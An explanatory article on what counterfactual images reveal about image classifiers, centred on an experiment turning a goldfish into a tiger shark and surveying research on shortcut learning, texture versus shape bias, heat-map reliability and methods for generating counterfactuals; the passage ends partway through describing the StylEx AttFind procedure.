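# What counterfactual images show about how classifiers see: apparent colour blindness and other surprises

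## What did a goldfish turned into a shark suggest about a classifier?

An image classifier is a trained computer model that scores an image against a fixed list of labels, such as "goldfish" or "tiger shark". The label with the highest score is its answer. Developers usually judge a classifier by how often that answer is right, but a high success rate doesn't show which properties of the image the classifier used, and these can differ from the ones a person would use. One way to find out is to alter an image until the classifier gives a different label, then compare the two versions. The altered version is called a counterfactual image, and learning about a classifier from such comparisons is called counterfactual probing.

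*What science can do with computer vision using cutting-edge XAI*, the published version of a talk by Phil Teare, describes his attempt to turn a photograph of a goldfish into a tiger shark. He used an off-the-shelf classifier whose labels included both animals, and changed the pixels in whatever way raised the tiger shark score. After he improved the procedure, shark-like features began to appear, most clearly in the face, but the fish was still gold and still had the outline of a goldfish.

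Teare attributed the fish's colour to the model's training. He had downloaded the model from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and its developers had trained it with colour jitter, which randomly shifts the colours of the training images. The model had learned from images in which colour was unreliable, "so it was actually colorblind", and he was not surprised that the fish did not turn grey. He attributed the outline to the model's design. It was a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters across an image, and Teare thinks that such networks register the relative distances between parts of an object poorly. He suggests that transformers, a newer type of model, might do better.

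Teare then repeated the exercise with other classifiers. EfficientNet-B5, a larger model of the same family, produced more detail, including body markings that were more often spots than stripes, but the markings also spread into the background. VGG16, an older network with a very different design, gave results much like those of the smaller EfficientNet-B1. With Inception v3 the goldfish hardly changed at all. Teare suspects that this network's branching structure makes it hard to trace a score back to individual pixels. The unchanged image would then reflect a limitation of the method, and would not show that Inception v3 ignores everything that distinguishes a shark from a goldfish. In the same set of experiments, however, he took the unchanged gold colour as a fact about the classifier.

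He concludes more generally that "classifiers do not perceive the world as we always assume", and that people will not know about such differences until they look. He compares the exercise to interviewing a job candidate after reading their exam results.

### What kind of evidence the case is

AI Accelerator Institute's profile page *Phil Teare* lists him as Head of Machine Perception at the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca, and this talk is the only item under his name. The talk is undated. The programme of the University of Cambridge's *Trustworthy AI in Imaging* lists him in the same post in September 2023, and his remark that diffusion models (a type of image-generating model) were then "exploding onto the scene" would fit a date around that time.

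The source is an industry talk for a general technical audience, and Teare shows only one goldfish. He gives no scores for the images before or after the change, so a reader cannot tell how high the classifier scored the shark label. He also doesn't say how strong the colour jitter was and, most importantly, reports no test in which only the colour changed. A smaller problem, which doesn't affect his argument, is that he says he chose the goldfish because it is the first class in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs widely used to train classifiers. In the label list for Hugging Face's *imagenet 1k*, the goldfish is second, after the tench.

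Teare calls his method COLIN ("Counter Observational Latent InterrogatioN"). Searches of the web and the main archives of preprints and medical papers found no paper on it, so the details needed to repeat the goldfish experiment appear not to be public. The case is best treated as an observation with a proposed explanation.

### From pixels to scores

A classifier receives a colour image as a grid of pixels, each consisting of three numbers for the intensity of red, green and blue. Each number lies between 0 and 255, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. In an example from a Seoul National University course note, a photograph of a cat is 248 pixels wide and 400 tall, so the classifier's input is a list of 297,600 numbers, three for each pixel. Stanford's *Image Classification* (2025), a lecture for an introductory course, uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between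 such a grid of numbers and the word "cat".

The simplest classifier crosses this gap with a weighted sum. For each label it holds one weight for every number in the image, multiplies each number by its weight, and adds up the results. For a single pixel with intensities R, G and B, the contribution to a label's score is

w_R × R + w_G × G + w_B × B

where the three values of w are the weights for that pixel and that label. *Linear Classification* (2017), a copy of notes from a Stanford course, illustrates this with the label "ship". Photographs of ships often have water at the sides, so one would expect positive weights for blue there and negative weights for red and green. More blue then means a higher ship score.

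The same formula shows when such a classifier would ignore colour. The table compares three pixels under two invented sets of weights.

| Pixel | R, G, B | Contribution with weights −1, −1, +2 | Contribution with weights +1, +1, +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 240, 150, 30 | −330 | 420 |
| Grey | 140, 140, 140 | 0 | 420 |
| Blue | 30, 150, 240 | +300 | 420 |

The score rises from orange to blue when the weights are unequal, but the three pixels score the same when the weights are equal, because the score then depends only on the sum of the three intensities, a rough measure of brightness. A classifier with equal weights at every pixel and for every label would give identical scores to an orange fish and a grey fish of matching brightness. It would still respond to light and dark, and so to outlines and markings.

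The networks that Teare used are more complicated. They contain millions of weights in many layers, each of which works on the output of the layer before, with steps other than addition between the sums. The effect of one orange pixel therefore depends on the pixels around it. Orange on a fin may raise the goldfish score, while the same orange in the background may have no effect. Nobody can read the influence of colour from the weights of such a network, as one can from the table, so researchers use indirect methods such as counterfactual probing.

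### Training, features and invariance

Developers set a classifier's weights by training it, rather than choosing them by hand. The University of Washington lecture slides *Loss Functions Optimization* divide the task into two parts: defining a loss function, which measures how bad the classifier's scores are on a set of images with known labels, and finding the weights that make this loss as small as possible. Training starts from random weights, which give useless scores. A program then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, adjusts all the weights a little accordingly, and repeats this over many images. When a photograph labelled "goldfish" gets a low goldfish score, the adjustment raises that score for similar inputs.

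The loss depends on the scores and the correct labels, and does not specify whether the classifier should use fins, outlines or colours. A feature is any property of an image that could affect the scores, and training strengthens the influence of whichever features help to lower the loss. A classifier relies on a feature to the degree that its scores change when that feature changes and the rest of the image stays fixed. In the table, the classifier with unequal weights relies on colour and the one with equal weights does not.

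Some changes to an image should not change a classifier's answer. *Data Augmentation Principles*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of a cat photograph, which still shows a cat when flipped from left to right. A classifier that gives the same output for both versions is invariant to flipping. More generally, a classifier with output f(x) for image x is invariant to a change T when f(T(x)) = f(x) for every image in question. Invariance can also be approximate, with scores that change only slightly.

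Developers can encourage an invariance through data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image while keeping its label. *Image Augmentation*, a chapter of another online textbook, Dive into Deep Learning, explains that cropping a photograph in different ways puts the object in different positions, so the model depends less on position, and that varying brightness and colour makes the model less sensitive to colour. The altered images need not look natural. Albumentations' *What Is Image Augmentation?*, part of the documentation of a widely used software library, describes colour jitter so extreme that a red parrot turns purple. No lighting would produce such a photograph, but the bird is still recognisably a parrot, so the label is still correct.

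Strong colour jitter would make the same goldfish photograph orange one time, greenish another and violet a third, always with the label "goldfish". Weights that respond to orange would help with the first copy and fail on the other two, while weights that respond to the shape of the tail would help with all three, so training would favour the tail. Teare's explanation relies on this mechanism, which is plausible. But Dive into Deep Learning claims only that augmentation reduces sensitivity to colour, which is weaker than "colorblind", and the size of the reduction has to be measured.

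### Counterfactual images

The word "counterfactual" comes from reasoning about what would have happened if something had been different. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging based on diffusion models* begins with the example of a patient who might have had severe side effects if her doctors had given her a certain drug. For images, the corresponding question is how a healthy person's scan would have to look for a classifier to label it diseased. The paper defines a counterfactual image as an artificial one with minimal, realistic and meaningful changes that change the classifier's decision to a chosen label.

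*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which any image that changes the classification is in principle a counterfactual, and its closeness to the original determines how good the explanation is. A photograph of a real tiger shark would then be a counterfactual for the goldfish, but a very poor one. Almost everything in it is different, so nothing indicates which difference mattered. Keeping the change small makes the comparison informative. If only the face of the fish is different and the label has changed, the face is a good candidate for the cause.

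Teare applies the same reasoning in reverse to the gold colour. The procedure could change any pixel to raise the tiger shark score, so if a greyer body had raised it, one might expect the fish to have turned grey. It stayed gold, so colour presumably made little difference. This inference is less secure than the one from a changed face to its influence, because a feature can also stay the same when the procedure can reach the new label more easily through other changes, or when it works badly on the network, as Teare suspected it did on Inception v3.

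### What "colour-blind" would mean

Most people with colour blindness still see some colours, but certain pairs, often reds and greens, look alike or nearly alike to them. They can still recognise most objects, because outline, brightness, texture and surroundings are usually enough.

Human colour blindness is a useful but inexact comparison for a classifier. It usually arises in the light-sensitive cells of the eye, so some of the information about colour never reaches the brain. A standard classifier receives all three colour values for every pixel, so if it is colour-blind, the cause must be what its weights do with those values. A network may also distinguish orange from grey in its early layers and still give both the same label. Similarly, a person can see that a car is red without needing the colour to recognise it as a car, and few people would call that person colour-blind.

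In the most practical sense, a classifier is colour-blind to the extent that it gives the same answers when only colour changes. Colour blindness in this sense comes in degrees, because scores can shift a little without changing the top label. It can also differ from class to class. For example, a classifier might give the same answer for a tiger shark in any colour and still need yellow to tell a lemon from a lime. For Teare's goldfish, the direct check would be to make a grey copy of the original photograph, keeping the brightness, outline and markings the same, and compare the goldfish and tiger shark scores for the two images.

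## Why do classifiers use features that people do not expect?

Training rewards a classifier only for correct labels, so it can learn to use any feature that predicts the label in the training images, whether or not people would use it. For example, if every goldfish in the training images is orange with a short, rounded outline and every tiger shark is grey with a long, pointed one, a classifier could learn to distinguish them by colour alone or by outline alone. The table compares these two possible classifiers.

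| Image | Colour | Outline | Correct label | Answer by colour | Answer by outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training image 1 | orange | short | goldfish | goldfish | goldfish |
| Training image 2 | orange | short | goldfish | goldfish | goldfish |
| Training image 3 | grey | long | tiger shark | tiger shark | tiger shark |
| Training image 4 | grey | long | tiger shark | tiger shark | tiger shark |
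| New image | grey | short | goldfish | tiger shark | goldfish |

Both classifiers label all four training images correctly, so the labels give no reason to prefer one over the other. The two could also agree on thousands of test images from the same collection while relying on different features, because colour and outline go together there too. An image that has one feature without the other, such as the grey goldfish in the last row, is needed to reveal the difference. A real network could also combine colour and outline in any proportion, which makes it even harder to guess from its success rate how much it relies on each.

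Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have separated them by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned position. It labelled new images correctly when they followed the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing when the stars and moons appeared elsewhere. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change is called a shortcut.

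The features a network learns depend partly on its design and its loss function. The star-and-moon network had separate weights for every position in the image. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this would have ruled out the shortcut. The usual loss function also encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, even if other features would predict the labels equally well.

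### Sheep and a spotted sofa

Many features occur together in ordinary photographs. Cows usually stand on grass, for example, and Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that failed to recognise a cow on a beach. They also cite one that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. In 2018 Janelle Shane, who writes about the mistakes of AI systems, tested a commercial system that describes photographs on pictures of sheep in unusual places and colours. It described sheep indoors as cats, sheep in people's arms as dogs, and sheep dyed orange as flowers. These were informal trials on hand-picked photographs, but colour apparently affected the description of the orange sheep more than the animal's outline did, whereas Teare inferred the reverse from his goldfish.

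Another popular example, from a 2015 blog post, is a leopard-print sofa that a classifier trained on ImageNet labelled as a spotted cat. A remark in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) suggests a reason. Sofas come in many patterns, while a leopard's fur varies little from one animal to the next. Training may therefore give surface pattern little weight in the sofa score and a great deal in the leopard score, which would lead the classifier to label a spotted sofa as a leopard. Spots are good evidence for a leopard in nearly every photograph that contains them, so a classifier that depends on them makes few mistakes except on unusual images such as the sofa.

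### Outline against surface

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) created this kind of conflict in a controlled experiment. (CNN stands for convolutional neural network.) They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to combine one object's shape with a different object's texture. They defined shape as all the contours that describe an object's form, including those inside its outline. In their best-known image, a cat has the skin of an elephant.

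The researchers made 1,280 such images from 16 everyday categories, such as cat, elephant, car and clock. They used only source pictures that all four networks had labelled correctly, so that an odd answer would not simply reflect a failure to recognise the original picture. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture, and said that there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers mapped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet labels to the same 16 categories.

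They then counted the answers that matched the shape and those that matched the texture, leaving out answers that matched neither. The measure is

share of shape answers = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

| Who or what gave the answers | Share of shape answers |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

All four networks are convolutional, and later work usually used ResNet-50 as its reference point. ResNet-50 labelled the cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant" with a score of 63.9%, and none of its top three labels was a kind of cat.

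One explanation is that ImageNet doesn't require a network to use an object's overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested a version of ResNet-50 that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to contain the outline of an animal. The correct label was still among its five highest-scoring labels for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the standard network.

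To test whether different training images would make ResNet-50 rely less on texture, researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that shape still predicted the label but texture no longer did. The network trained on these images gave 81% shape answers, up from 22%, on test images whose shape and texture conflicted. Its design had not changed, so the low figure came from the original training images. However, the retrained network did worse on ordinary photographs, with the correct label among its top five for 82.6% of them, about ten points fewer than before. A network trained on both sets and then fine-tuned on ordinary photographs did slightly better on them than the original.

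These results may help explain why Teare's goldfish kept its outline as well as its colour. VGG-16, one of the networks he tried, had the lowest share of shape answers in the table. If surface patterns largely decide such a network's scores, a procedure can raise the shark score with little change to the outline.

Baker and colleagues removed texture as a cue by testing AlexNet and VGG-19 (a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16) on 40 outline drawings that people named easily. Neither network's first answer was correct for any drawing, and the correct label ranked 328th out of 1,000 on average. VGG-19 gave "envelope" as its first or second answer for 14 of the drawings, probably because a white area with thin black lines resembles a photograph of an addressed envelope. Photographs of glass figurines led to similar errors, such as "can opener" for a polar bear and "web site" for a goose.

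Outline drawings look very different from the training photographs, so a classifier's failure on them doesn't show that it ignores shape in ordinary photographs. Baker and colleagues concede this. Their results were more mixed in another experiment, which used silhouettes filled with the texture of something else. VGG-19 scored the shape label above the texture label for 14 of 20 artefacts but only 3 of 20 animals.

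In their last experiment, Baker and colleagues tested the effects of overall shape and edge detail separately. When they rearranged an object so that its overall shape was lost but its edge details survived, people's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they altered the small details of the contour and kept the overall shape, people had no trouble but the networks failed. They concluded that the networks used local shape, meaning short stretches of edge and the angles between them, and had no access to the shape of the whole object.

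### Later challenges to the texture result

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute the 2018 conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They argue that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture category gets more of the image than the shape category does. Small contours also survive in the texture, so some "texture" answers may be responses to local shape. The human participants' response icons were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

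The researchers preferred to weaken one feature at a time in ordinary photographs and measure how much accuracy remained. They weakened texture by smoothing surfaces while keeping the main edges. They disrupted local shape by cutting each photograph into a grid of 36 pieces and shuffling them, and overall shape by doing the same with nine larger pieces. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons.

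| Accuracy kept after the change | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local shape disrupted | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Overall shape disrupted | 83% | – | – |
| Texture smoothed | 80% | – | – |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this dependence. This fits well with the last experiment by Baker and colleagues. EfficientNet, the family that includes two of Teare's networks, remained strongly dependent on local shape.

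The accuracy percentages don't compare shape and texture evenly, because the experiment removed more of the shape than of the texture. By the researchers' measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 pieces left less than a fifth of the shape. A network that keeps 80% of its accuracy after losing half of the texture may still depend on the other half. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that ResNet-50 needs local shape, but weaker evidence that it can do without texture.

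In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in the 2018 images. They calculated how far the answers agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. In one image, which combines a keyboard with elephant skin, the keyboard is unrecognisable.

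They also object to the measure, which counts only answers that match an image's shape or texture. A network that gives the shape label for 8% of images and the texture label for 2% scores 80% for shape. So does a network that gives the shape label for 80% and the texture label for 20%, although it recognises far more. When convolutional networks were free to use all 1,000 labels, they gave the shape label for 4% of the old images on average and the texture label for 21%. About three answers in four matched neither, so the measure excludes them.

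Kim and colleagues built a replacement test from 20 categories, half with a distinctive shape, such as the hourglass, and half with a distinctive texture, such as brain coral. They present shape and texture separately and record how high the network ranks the correct label. ResNet-50's texture preference is 0.77 on the old images but 0.49, almost exactly even, on the new ones. However, the new test measures how well a network can use each feature on its own, while the old one measures which feature determines the label when the two conflict. A network might therefore recognise an hourglass by its shape and still label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

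### Newer models on the same test

The networks of 2018 are poor guides to later ones, many of which learn from more than labelled photographs. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) claimed that a very large vision transformer came closer than other models to people's reliance on shape rather than texture. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and relates each patch to all the others. Teare had suggested that transformers might handle the arrangement of parts better.

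Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly finds that conventionally trained networks still give texture answers and that other kinds of training reduce them. In *Learning More by Seeing Less* (2025), a small ResNet trained on line drawings and then colour photographs gave clearly more shape answers than one trained on photographs alone. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports more shape answers from generative models, which learn how whole images look as well as how to tell categories apart, though the results varied considerably between categories. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) used its own conflict set, made from small images. Standard networks still gave mostly texture answers on this set, and language guidance during training shifted the answers towards shape.

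Large general-purpose networks favour shape more clearly on some tests than on others. Kim and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP, which learned by matching images to captions. Only one differed reliably from an even split between shape and texture on the 2018 images, but all three favoured shape on the new images. All three versions of DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, also favoured shape on the new images.

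*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests overall shape more strictly, using pairs of images made of the same small patches, so that only the arrangement of the patches distinguishes the two objects. DINOv2 and two networks trained with language, EVA-CLIP and SigLIP2, were among the best. Networks trained only on labels scored lower, even when their ordinary accuracy was similar. Baker and colleagues' finding that networks have no access to overall shape therefore doesn't apply to all current networks.

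In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the 2018 test to a range of vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. They asked each model to choose the best of the 16 categories for each image. The share of shape answers ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, compared with 22% for ResNet-50 and 96% for people. Changing only the wording of the question could move the share down to 49% or up to 72% without much effect on accuracy, so the balance between shape and texture in these models depends on the question as well as on the training. The models were of the generation of GPT-4V and Gemini 1.0, and their scores shouldn't be assumed to hold for the newer models that have replaced them.

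### From the same answer to the same strategy

When a classifier labels a cat correctly, people tend to assume that it used the same features they would have used. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) call this the "same strategy assumption" and illustrate it with a story about rats. Researchers had trained rats to find their way through a maze, apparently using small differences in the colour of the walls, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint. Once the researchers controlled for smell, the rats' apparent skill with colours disappeared.

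As the table at the start of this section shows, a classifier can get the right answer by using any feature that predicts it. The only reason people expect it to use shape is that they use shape themselves. Geirhos and colleagues therefore adapt a rule from animal psychology and recommend not crediting a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its results equally well.

Different answers from people and machines are not conclusive either. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) distinguishes what a system can do in principle, its competence, from what it does in a particular test, its performance. Infants know something about gravity, since they stare longer at an object that floats without support, but they still drop their toys because their hands are clumsy. Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines often overlook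 such constraints.

People and classifiers work under different constraints. Human vision is sharp and coloured at the centre of the gaze but blurred and nearly colour-blind towards the edges, whereas a classifier may receive the same detail everywhere. When researchers altered pictures of cats to fool networks that received their images through a model of the human retina, the altered cats also looked like dogs to people, at least at a brief glance. A classifier also has to pick one of its labels, even for a meaningless pattern. When people had to choose from labels like these for such patterns, they agreed with the networks more often than expected by chance.

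A fair test may require different materials for people and networks. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply if the patch shrinks slightly further. Networks show the same sharp drop when researchers select patches to suit them. In an earlier test that used the same patches for both, the networks' accuracy declined gradually, which seemed to show a basic difference. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that critics tend to overestimate human ability when they compare machines with people.

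Firestone treats the cat with elephant skin as a case of hidden competence. The same kind of network classified by shape after training on restyled images, so convolutional networks could use shape but had not done so because ImageNet did not require it. This is a good argument against taking the 2018 result as proof that such networks cannot use shape, but a weaker one against a claim about a particular trained classifier. The ResNet-50 that a developer downloads has weights learned from ImageNet, and it will label the cat as an elephant even if a different training set would have led to another answer. Similarly, whether Teare's classifier was colour-blind depends on its own weights, and other networks of the same design may differ.

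Some differences also remain when the comparison is fair. In Firestone's example, the viewer decides whether two simple shapes are the same or different. Nine convolutional networks performed at or near chance, although the images were plain and people and machines chose between the same two answers. In one version, people learned the task from six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million.

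## How is an image changed until a classifier changes its answer?

The most common tool for finding out what a classifier responds to is a heat map, which leaves the image unchanged and marks each pixel by how much it contributed to a score. One simple version calculates how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. For the goldfish, the map might be bright over the body and dark over the water, which would suggest that the classifier used the fish and not its surroundings.

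The map would not show which property of the fish mattered. The orange colour, the pattern of scales and the outline of the body occupy the same pixels, so a classifier that relies on colour and one that relies on texture could produce the same map. Google's *Explaining in Style* (2021) makes this point about size and colour, and adds that a heat map can show which areas to change but not how to change them. An article on the website Machine Learning for Science notes that an expert still has to work out why the highlighted part led to the answer. A counterfactual image shows what kind of change went with the new label, such as the fish turning grey or growing stripes.

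### Heat maps and a watermark

Heat maps may also have a more basic problem, that they don't show what a network has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience*. They collected 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and made three sets of training images. In the first set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped to predict the label. In the second, half of each had it, so it didn't help. The third had no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks on each set and tested them on new images of all three kinds.

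The table gives the chance, in per cent, that a network scores a randomly chosen dog picture as more dog-like than a randomly chosen cat picture. Guessing would give 50.

| Watermark in training | Tested: mostly on dogs | Tested: equally on both | Tested: no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Equally on both | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

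The networks in the first row had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut, and did much worse when it stopped predicting the label. Those in the second row did about equally well on all three tests. If heat maps show what a network has learned, they should highlight the watermark much more for the networks in the first row than for those in the second.

The maps were almost the same whether or not the watermark had predicted the label in training. With all five heat-map methods, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was there and about the average when it was not, whatever the training. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance across all the networks. Whether it had predicted the label explained only 2% to 3% of the variation between the first two groups. A simple edge-detection filter, which involves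 no classifier, produced similar maps.

In a second experiment, the researchers brightened or darkened whole photographs of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in the brightened images and less in the darkened ones, again largely regardless of the training. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect what is conspicuous in the image.

The study covers only five methods at their default settings, on convolutional networks with two labels. It is also reasonable for a heat map to give the watermark some importance even for the third group, because an unfamiliar object can disturb a network's scores, and that group did somewhat worse when watermarks appeared. This reasoning applies less to the second group, whose success hardly depended on the watermark. Heat maps therefore seem a poor way to distinguish features that a network relies on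 from those that merely stand out.

### The objective

A counterfactual method runs the classifier on the altered image, so it establishes directly that the alteration changed the answer. Call the original image x, the altered image x′ and the chosen new label y′. The task is to find the x′ that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

score of y′ for x′ − λ × d(x, x′)

Here d(x, x′) is the distance between the two images, for instance the sum of the absolute differences between their pixel values. The number λ determines how heavily changes to the image are penalised. If λ is very large, the best choice is to leave the image unchanged, and if it is zero, the original image has no influence on the result.

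Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the same task with two conditions in place of a price:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) < 0 and x′ ∈ M

In this version, f is positive when the classifier gives the original label and negative when it gives another, and M is the set of realistic images. Ensuring that x′ belongs to M has been the difficult part.

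The usual method is like training, except that a program adjusts the image's pixels and keeps the classifier's weights fixed. The program first calculates the gradient, which gives how quickly the new label's score would rise as each number in the image increased. It then changes each number slightly in the direction that raises the score.

The next table uses invented figures to show how such a step changes one orange pixel of the goldfish. The program moves each intensity by 100 times its gradient, and λ is 0.015.

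| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original intensity | 240 | 150 | 30 |
| Gradient of the tiger shark score | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| Proposed change | −2 | −1 | +3 |
| Gain in score | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Price of the change | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.045 |

The gain from changing red and blue exceeds the penalty, but the gain from changing green does not. The best choice is therefore to leave green at 150, and the pixel becomes 238, 150, 33, which is very slightly less orange. A penalty on the sum of absolute differences tends to leave many numbers unchanged and to concentrate the change where it has most effect. The program then recalculates the gradient, since the effect of each pixel depends on the others, and repeats the step until the new label has the highest score.

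With λ at zero, the procedure becomes activation maximisation, which adjusts an image only to raise a chosen score or the activity of a chosen unit in the network. Google's DeepDream made this method famous. *Designing Counterfactual Generators using Deep Model Inversion* (2021) describes DeepDream as starting from a noisy image and changing its pixels while discouraging abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Teare, who started from DeepDream, finds its images too "psychedelic" to show what triggered the score. He compares them to clouds, where a viewer notices a familiar shape and imagines the rest. The shark-like face he noticed on his goldfish calls for the same caution, since he judged it by eye.

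### Changes that nobody can see

Plain gradient steps usually change the label, but the altered image often looks exactly like the original. The photograph of a cat in the first section consisted of 297,600 numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 255. Suppose that moving any one of them by 1 in the right direction adds 0.0001 to the score for "airliner". Moving all of them by 1 would then add almost 30 points to the score, and nobody would notice the change in the image. Real networks don't add up their inputs this simply, but small effects accumulate in them in much the same way.

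The result is an adversarial perturbation, which changes the classifier's answer but is too small for people to notice. In Teare's example, an altered photograph of a pig still looks like a pig, but the classifier labels it "airliner".

The penalty on distance makes this outcome more likely. The faint pattern in the example adds up to a distance of 297,600. Repainting an area of 100 by 100 pixels, perhaps to give the fish a new snout, changes 30,000 numbers, and if each moves by 50 the distance is 1.5 million. A procedure that looks for the smallest sufficient change will therefore favour the faint pattern. *Clarity* (2022) reports the problem even for small pictures of handwritten digits. Plain steps sometimes worked when the original was already close to its counterfactual, but they could not turn just any digit into a realistic example of another.

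An adversarial perturbation shows that a classifier's scores respond to patterns invisible to people, but it doesn't show whether the classifier uses features such as fins or colour. To find that out, a method has to avoid such patterns, and each way of avoiding them assumes something about what images should look like.

### Blurring between steps

Teare's method, COLIN, alters the image without a second model. He says the program repeatedly blurs the image and then takes steps that raise the new label's score, until a natural-looking image builds up. He took the idea from diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in stages. He also credits better choices of classifier and optimisation procedure, and says that different random starting points give different versions of the altered image.

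Teare doesn't explain why blurring helps, but it probably does so by weakening adversarial patterns, which consist largely of fine detail that varies from pixel to pixel. Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood. If a step raises one pixel by 3 and lowers the next by 3, the average change is zero and the blur removes it, but if the step raises both by 3, the change survives. Repeated blurring therefore leaves broader changes in place. A change of colour across the whole body would survive too, so blurring alone does not explain why the goldfish stayed gold.

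### Using a classifier that resists perturbations

Another remedy is to use a classifier that has been trained on correctly labelled images containing adversarial perturbations, until such patterns no longer mislead it. Raising this classifier's score for a new label takes larger and more recognisable changes. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method that relies on such a classifier. The method raises the new label's score as far as possible while keeping the image within a fixed distance of the original. The resulting images show meaningful changes, though sometimes with artefacts.

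These robust classifiers are less accurate on ordinary photographs than the best standard ones, so developers who want high accuracy will usually choose a standard classifier. A counterfactual image made with a robust classifier shows how that classifier behaves, not how the standard one does.

### Swapping patches from another photograph

In 2019, Goyal and colleagues used material from a real photograph that the classifier already gives the new label, instead of painting changes into the image. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) describes the procedure. The program runs both photographs through most of the network, up to a layer that represents each image as a coarse grid of cells, each holding a list of numbers for its part of the picture. It tries replacing each cell of the first image with each cell of the second, keeps the replacement that most raises the new label's score, and repeats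 this until the classifier's answer changes. With a seven-by-seven grid, the first round involves 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible swaps.

A swap can put a piece of wing where a head was, which is of little use to a viewer. *Making Heads or Tails* therefore adds a second network that compares the content of the cells, so that heads tend to replace heads. It also draws on several photographs instead of one.

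The patches come from a real photograph, so no generator can have invented them. But *Explaining in Style* points out that the edited images are often unrealistic. Each patch also brings its colour, texture and outline together. If a grey snout replaces an orange one and the answer changes, the cause could be the colour or the shape. Like a heat map, the method cannot separate the effects of features that share the same place.

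### Training a generator with the classifier

Most recent methods use a generator, a separate model that produces realistic images. A generator builds each image from a list of numbers much shorter than the list of pixels, and a program can search through these numbers instead of the pixels. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) uses essentially the same gradient steps that would produce an adversarial perturbation in the pixels, but applies them to the generator's numbers, which makes a faint pattern of noise much harder to produce.

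StylEx, the method of *Explaining in Style*, trains its generator for one particular classifier. The generator is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. StylEx uses StyleGAN2, a type of GAN that tends to have internal numbers that each control one visible attribute, such as how far a mouth is open.

During training, an encoder turns each photograph x into a short list of numbers. The program attaches the classifier's output for x to this list, and the generator rebuilds the photograph from both. The loss has four parts:

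loss = realism + regularisation + reconstruction + classifier

The realism part penalises images that look artificial, the regularisation part keeps the generator's behaviour smooth, and the reconstruction part penalises differences from the original photograph. The classifier part penalises differences between the classifier's outputs for the original and the rebuilt image. Without this part, a generator trained on photographs of the retina might leave out faint signs of disease because they take up few pixels, which would make it useless for explaining a classifier that depends on them.

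A search procedure called AttFind then looks for the attributes that matter:

1. Take a set of images to which the classifier does not give the label y.
2. In each image, move one of the generator's internal numbers up and then down, and record how the score of y changes.
3. Repeat this for every internal number, and average the effects over the images.
4. Keep the number with the largest average effect, and set aside the images in which it had a large effect.
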